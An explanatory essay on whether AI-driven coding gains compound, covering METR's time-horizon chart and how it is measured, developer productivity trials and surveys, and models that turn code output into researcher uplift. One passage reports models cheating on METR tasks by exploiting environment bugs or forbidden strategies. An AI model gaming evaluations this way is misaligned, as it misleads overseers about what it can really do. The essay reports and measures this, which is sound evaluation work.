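# Whether AI coding gains compound, and what five-year forecasts of AI capability rest on

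## What it means for AI gains to compound

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works on software by itself over many steps, running commands, reading the results and correcting its work. Coding agents improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026. The companies that build them also rely on them, since much of the work of making a better AI model is writing code, running experiments and checking the results. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, progress could keep getting faster. The help could also raise the pace of progress once, with no further acceleration. A year of coding data is consistent with either possibility, and forecasts for 2031 differ greatly depending on which one the forecaster believes.

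In late 2025 the leading AI models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person five or six hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls this length a model's "time horizon". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Later that year the strongest models began to exceed the range of METR's tasks. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled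 researcher a few days. But the results of OpenAI's agents are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that they finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of models after training.

### Capability, output and pace

People who argue about coding agents often confuse three quantities, though a gain in one doesn't necessarily lead to a gain in the next. Capability is what a model can do, as measured by tests. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher or engineer produces in a given time. The pace of progress is how fast AI capability is improving, as a multiple of an earlier rate. At a pace of 2, a company makes in six months the progress that used to take it a year.

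Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how directly better benchmark results turn into productivity, because fitting a tool into real work creates frictions. Most benchmarks also test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas deserve an experiment. Naam (2026) goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the task lengths inferred from models' general benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. The inferred lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Because the inferred lengths are estimates, the exact ratios are unreliable, but only a very large error could account for a gap of that size.

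Gains in output also don't translate fully into a faster pace of work. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. An agent that doubles the speed of the coding saves a quarter of the week, so the whole job goes only a third faster. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. Its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company thinks the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind those increases because research has many potential bottlenecks.

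Company statistics therefore need to be sorted by what they measure. A second post in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Of these, only the index tracks capability, while the other two count activity. Even with the index, only a change in slope would show a change in the pace of progress. Spending is weaker evidence than any of these because it is an input. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

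METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a doubled pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from that pace to the uplift that would produce it, which is 2.5 to 3 times. AI models get better because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, its rate has to more than double for the total to double. If algorithms account for half of all progress, algorithmic progress must go three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they account for two thirds, it must go 2.5 times as fast.

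Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain, Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times instead of 2.5 to 3, which requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the guess to about 10. Cotra grants that this number is very uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. But it explains how an engineer who reports a tenfold uplift and an analyst who finds that the pace of progress has doubled could both be right about the same company at the same time.

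### Three shapes of growth

Something grows exponentially at a constant rate when it doubles in equal stretches of time. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives the example of "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into AI with the efficiency of the algorithms, and which has grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it increases a thousandfold in three years and a millionfold in six, but the growth rate stays the same from year to year.

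A one-off speedup raises the pace of progress once, after which the pace stays constant. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates in *Speed-up calculator* that such a speedup would make software progress 3.3 times as fast if AI took over AI research completely and no runaway growth followed. If software and growth in computing power each account for half of AI progress, progress as a whole would be about 2.1 times as fast. Davidson calls the inputs quick best guesses. The estimate is useful mainly because it puts a number on the speedup without runaway growth and suggests that it could be substantial.

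If a company releases one model far above the trend and then keeps improving at the old rate, the jump is easy to mistake for a speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing such a jump at Mythos, with the same rate of improvement before and after it, but argues that including the company's unreleased models rules out this reading. The argument therefore relies on a handful of internal models at a single company.

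AI gains compound when each gain in capability raises the pace of later gains. Compound interest doesn't meet this definition, because a savings account at a fixed 5% grows exponentially but at a constant rate. It would if the bank raised the interest rate as the balance grew. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls compounding "accelerating AI progress", meaning that each step in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the step before.

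Davidson and colleagues use human population growth as a historical example. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways to farm it, so food supply more than doubled when the population did. The researchers add that such growth is always part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears some limit.

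A feedback loop alone does not guarantee compounding, as Davidson and colleagues illustrate with an example. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and 2 of those go back in as new input, so input grows by 1%. Once input reaches 400 units, the growth rate depends on how much output has risen. If output has doubled to 40, reinvesting the same share adds 4 units, and input still grows by 1%. If output is 50, growth rises to 1.25%, and if it is 30, growth falls to 0.75%. All three cases have the same feedback loop, but growth accelerates only when output more than doubles. Evidence that AI helps to build AI therefore shows that the loop exists, but not that growth will accelerate.

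### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

Most well-known charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the climb from one hour to ten is as tall as the climb from ten to a hundred. A straight line on such a chart, however steep, shows exponential growth at a constant rate. A one-off speedup puts a kink in the line, while compounding makes it curve upward along its whole length. Readers who see task lengths go from minutes to hours to days may feel that progress is speeding up because each step is larger than the last, but the growth rate may not have changed.

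AI may be contributing to progress even when the trend is a straight line. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In Cotra's account, companies made up for this in the past by hiring more people and buying more computing power, which kept the trend steady. AI could do the same for a trend that would otherwise slow. A faster pace is harder to sustain after a speedup. If hiring and computing power grow no faster than before, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. A company could therefore truthfully report more help from AI every quarter while its progress followed a straight line.

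Time horizons may measure AI progress unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the usual assumption held up fairly well elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly because AI has reached a range where longer tasks are barely harder, even if AI isn't improving any faster.

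When progress does speed up, several kinds of curve may fit the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models began with a jump in level and rose two to three times as steeply. That pattern is a one-off speedup, but on any single measure some curves that keep steepening also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures also focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

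### Five years at three paces

The difference between the shapes is easiest to see by calculating progress in three cases over five years. The unit is one year of progress at the old pace.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old pace continues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| The pace doubles once | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 62 |

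A one-off doubling and a yearly doubling look the same in the first year, when each brings two years' worth of progress. Their totals are 4 and 6 by the end of the second year, a difference that noisy benchmarks could easily hide, and 6 and 14 by the end of the third. More than half of the yearly doubling's five-year total of 62 comes in the fifth year, which is furthest from any data. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares the twelve months to October 2026 with the period before, so it belongs in the first column.

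The table leaves out intermediate cases. If the pace doubled in the first year and then rose by a quarter each year, the gains would still compound, but much more slowly, and the total would be about 16 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The total could also be less than 5, because the old pace depended on fast growth in computing power and staff, and that growth may slow with nothing to replace it.

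At a tenfold gain in effective compute per year, 5 years of progress is a factor of 100,000, 10 years is a factor of ten billion, and 62 years is a factor of one followed by 62 zeros. Progress would surely run into some limit long before 62 years' worth, so how long compounding lasts matters as much as whether it starts.

### What a five-year forecast has to settle

Anyone who extends the coding gains of 2025 and 2026 to 2031 has to answer three questions. The first is what tests of coding ability measure, and whether a longer time horizon means what it seems to mean. The second is how much more software people produce with agents, once the time spent checking and repairing the work is counted. The third is whether AI has already sped up AI research, or whether other causes explain the recent pace.

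If AI has made research faster, that speedup could lead to further speedups or fade. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into links that can each be strong or weak: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks the latest evidence favours acceleration but "still could go either way". A forecaster must also judge how long a trend observed over a year or two will continue, and whether gains in coding carry over to work where automatic tests can't check the answers.

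The remaining questions are about forecasting. Which past cases can fairly be compared with AI? How did earlier forecasts of AI progress turn out, and in which direction did they miss? What do current forecasts assume about each of the points above? Those assumptions matter because two forecasts can agree on every measurement up to 2026 and still differ as widely as 10 and 62 by 2031.

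## Measuring how long a software task AI can finish

Most forecasts that extend the recent coding gains start from one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. Even critics of the chart acknowledge its influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Each point on the chart is an estimate that METR reads off a fitted curve, not a direct measurement, and several choices in that process can change it.

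### From tasks to success rates

METR starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version behind its chart for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects that take 20 to 30 hours. A typical task might be to write a function or train a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that no single type of problem dominates.

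METR then times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Fithian notes that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

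Next, METR connects each AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions, and adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks. The model then attempts every task in the main set about six to eight times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. METR repeats the runs because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

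Some of the apparent successes are cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide which scores to change. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it.

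### The curve and its formula

METR now has a success rate for each model on each task. It fits a logistic curve to these rates, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each model by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

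horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.56. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.56 is about 0.084. Multiplying by 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about one hour. The same curve gives about 14 minutes at 90% and about 12 seconds at 99%, though the formula can produce a figure like the last one without enough useful data to support it. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would be very sensitive to broken ones. Even the choice between 50% and 80% changes the reported horizon by a factor of 12 in this example.

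A shallow curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small differences in performance. In the example, doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. If a model did ten percentage points better on long tasks, its estimated horizon could therefore roughly double. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so ten percentage points is about three of them.

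The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, not a model's chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all passed or all failed, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Users therefore can't count on an agent that fails a task to succeed on a second attempt.

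The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes a human, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

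### How the trend changed with the tasks

METR published its first trend in March 2025. The 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. METR also moved its tests to a different software platform, which had a relatively small effect. The new doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days.

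The third figure came in November 2026, after Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, some of which human reviewers score. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

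| Release | Task set | Doubling time | Implied growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks, 14 of them eight hours or longer | About 7 months, 2019 to 2025 | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer | 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Much of the apparent steady acceleration in the last column comes from changes in the period measured and the tasks used. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 165 days for models since 2023. The drop from 165 to 131 days came mainly from the new task set. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. When METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for models from before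 2023, the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days.

The November figure doesn't clearly show a further speedup either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is inside the January interval and longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models released since 2024. The data support a doubling time of roughly three to five months since 2023, shorter than the average since 2019, but don't show whether the pace rose during 2026.

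### When models outgrow the tasks

METR needed new tasks because the best models could complete nearly all the old ones. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. If the model passes almost everything, the data no longer determine that length well, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

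Alexander Barry's March 2026 research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, shows that better performance could shorten a model's time horizon. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, so it reaches 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop more steeply, which is also why the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

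Other reasonable choices moved the result by similar amounts. Using different curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the 50% horizon by 40%, to a little over seven hours. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are real. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

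The online critic shash42 had made that complaint in December 2025, in *How to game the METR plot*. The leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Because the topic of each task was public, a company could raise its models' scores by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The critic also suspected that the horizon adds little information beyond the percentage of tasks solved.

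A larger task set reduces these problems for a while. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, a set that covers tasks twice as long stays useful for only 3.6 months more. METR would have to keep doubling the length of its tasks at that rate, and each new task needs a human completion time.

### How reliable the human times are

Long tasks are the hardest to time. In version 1.1, METR had timed human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the other 26. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. The scale therefore has the fewest actual measurements at the task lengths that matter most for the newest models.

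Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks to see how large the errors in task length might be. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Errors this large probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task can rank among the longest partly because its length was overestimated. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but Barry stresses that the uncertainty is very high and can't rule out a correction of zero.

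METR treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), instead carried the uncertainty in these times throughout its calculation. It allowed for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks where no person had succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could correspond to anything from about 5 to about 28 hours.

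The two results are consistent. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, the line shifts without changing slope. The slope changes only if the factor varies with task length, and even then the effect can be modest. Suppose the horizon appears to have risen from 5 minutes to 12 hours, about 7.2 doublings, but the long tasks really take half as long as METR estimates. The true rise is then to 6 hours, about 6.2 doublings, and the doubling time is about 16% longer than it seemed.

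ErnestScribbler points to one bias of this kind that the available data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for long tasks come from faster people than the times for short tasks. Correcting for that could change the doubling time itself, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Some of the errors make AI look weaker than it is. METR sets a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts, even if half the people who tried the task failed. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to the fixed success rate itself. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring an AI to pass half of all very long tasks may hold it to a higher standard than a person. METR has given the human success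 rates little emphasis because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. The post argues that even an imperfect comparison with people is better than a fixed target. Neither side has good data on how often well-motivated professionals complete a 20-hour task.

Difficulty for AI might not rise steadily with human time, even if human time were measured perfectly. Fithian found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which mostly affects older models whose horizons fell between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the improved curves nearly match METR's own. The flat stretch therefore matters more for the estimated growth rate since 2023 than for the estimated horizons in 2026. GPT-4 started that period with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the doublings that followed may have been unusually easy.

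Fithian's paper, written with Drew Nguyen, also contains a result that supports METR. The researchers estimated each model's general ability on the 228 tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to track something real about the models, even where the conversion into minutes and hours is doubtful. But difficulty may not rise evenly with human time beyond 30 hours. It could level off again among tasks that take people several days, and horizons would then shoot up without much improvement in the models. It could also rise sharply, which would make progress appear to stall.

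### Clean tasks and messy work

Critics also object that METR's tasks are unlike most real work. Naam argues that any automatically scored benchmark favours tidy problems, because a program can only judge a task if someone has defined success in advance. Work inside a company is often vague, depends on earlier decisions and has no answer key. According to Faisal, Naam puts the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in actual use at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

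METR largely accepts this point. In its FAQ, it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and says that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. It also suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer with little background two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need far less time. METR defends the trend more than the level, since its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, though with very different horizons.

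Naam also disputes the trend, arguing that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This objection is more serious than a fixed gap between tests and real work, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. But the comparison is weakened by its use of benchmark horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. The inferred 80% horizon is almost nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. If a model instead had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, its 80% horizon would be only about 3.4 hours with the illustrative slope used above, or 13 times OpenAI's figure. With a steeper slope of β = 1, it would be 10 hours, or about 38 times OpenAI's figure. The difference between tests and real work is large in either case, but its size depends heavily on the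 slope, which METR's older tasks could not determine precisely for the best models.

For the same reasons, a horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a professional for a working day, because the professional knows the project, deals with other people and often works towards goals that no program can score. Even on software tasks much like METR's, the model fails about half of those that take a person eight hours, and someone has to check the work to find the failures.

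## How much coding agents add to software output

A coding agent that passes half of all eight-hour test tasks may add a great deal to a company's output or very little, depending on what employees would have produced without it and how long they spend checking its work. Nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so the closest substitute is a randomised trial, in which developers are allowed to use AI on a random selection of their tasks. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025, when coding agents were new. The result surprised both the developers and the experts who had tried to predict it.

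### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing longer code couldn't make them seem more productive.

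Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising, and say the results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models in the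 trial are also far weaker than those of late 2026. The finding that has held up best is the gap of about 40 percentage points between AI's effect on the developers' speed as they perceived it and as the researchers measured it.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It estimated a 4% cut for new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These cuts correspond to working about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

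Developers who took part had to give up AI on about half of their tasks, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers declined to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has one task that takes 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and another that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total time by 83%, but if the developer submits only the first task to the trial, the measured cut is 10%.

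Other problems made the data harder to interpret. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the gain and very weak evidence of its size. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration".

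*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain. These modest figures are weak evidence against enormous savings on the tasks that developers refused to submit. But those tasks may differ a lot from the submitted tasks where developers expected large savings.

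The refusals also show that developers valued AI enough to turn down paid work, though speed may not have been the only reason. In the first trial, some developers said their work took less effort with AI, and many kept using Cursor even though the measured effect was a slowdown.

### What people say they gain

Because trials are this hard to run, much of the evidence for 2026 comes from surveys. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

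The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even with no gain on any other task, this person appears to work 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But the website may matter little, and without AI the person would have spent that time on something more useful.

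Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR warns that even the answers about value may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative.

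Anthropic's employees reported larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower but finds large gains plausible.

METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would inflate the result, as in the website example. To avoid this, the March poll asked about projects that people would have worked on with or without AI, but respondents may still not have answered carefully. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's gain more accurately than the employee does.

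METR objected more strongly to a survey that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion on other grounds, but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. Weak surveys can therefore be used to understate AI's contribution as well as to overstate it.

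Records of people's work don't depend on memory, but they still don't show what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January and estimated that they finished their agent-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. It treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are roughly right, AI must have helped on those days. But the total was under 12 hours on three quarters of working days, and Epoch AI calls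 its estimates an upper bound.

### Eight times as much code

The most quoted figure about output also comes from *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Merging means adding finished changes to the company's shared code. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

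Anthropic says the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. It is also an average, so a few very prolific people could account for much of the increase. As the company produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put off this kind of cleanup, so it probably valued them at less than four years of an engineer's time.

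### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. Kwa's model is a production function, an equation that gives total output from the amount of each input. The inputs are code (C) and everything else a researcher does (N), such as planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, the equation is:

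research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. In this version, the best way to divide one's time stays the same however fast coding becomes. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so N also stays the same. If code output rises by a factor of M, then:

researcher uplift = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people suggested when asked. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

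Cobb-Douglas assumes that extra code can partly make up for less of the other work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so, and Cobb-Douglas sets it to 1. At σ = 0, more of either is useless without more of the other. At high values, either can easily replace the other.

For other values of σ, researchers should change how they divide their time. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers choose the best division, the model gives two equations:

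uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g, so Kwa finds the g that would lead to M = 8 and then calculates the uplift. When σ is 2 and β is 0.5, the first equation becomes uplift = (g + 1)/2, and the second becomes g²/uplift = 8. The solution is g ≈ 4.8 and an uplift of about 2.9. Kwa's results for a range of values are:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
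|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
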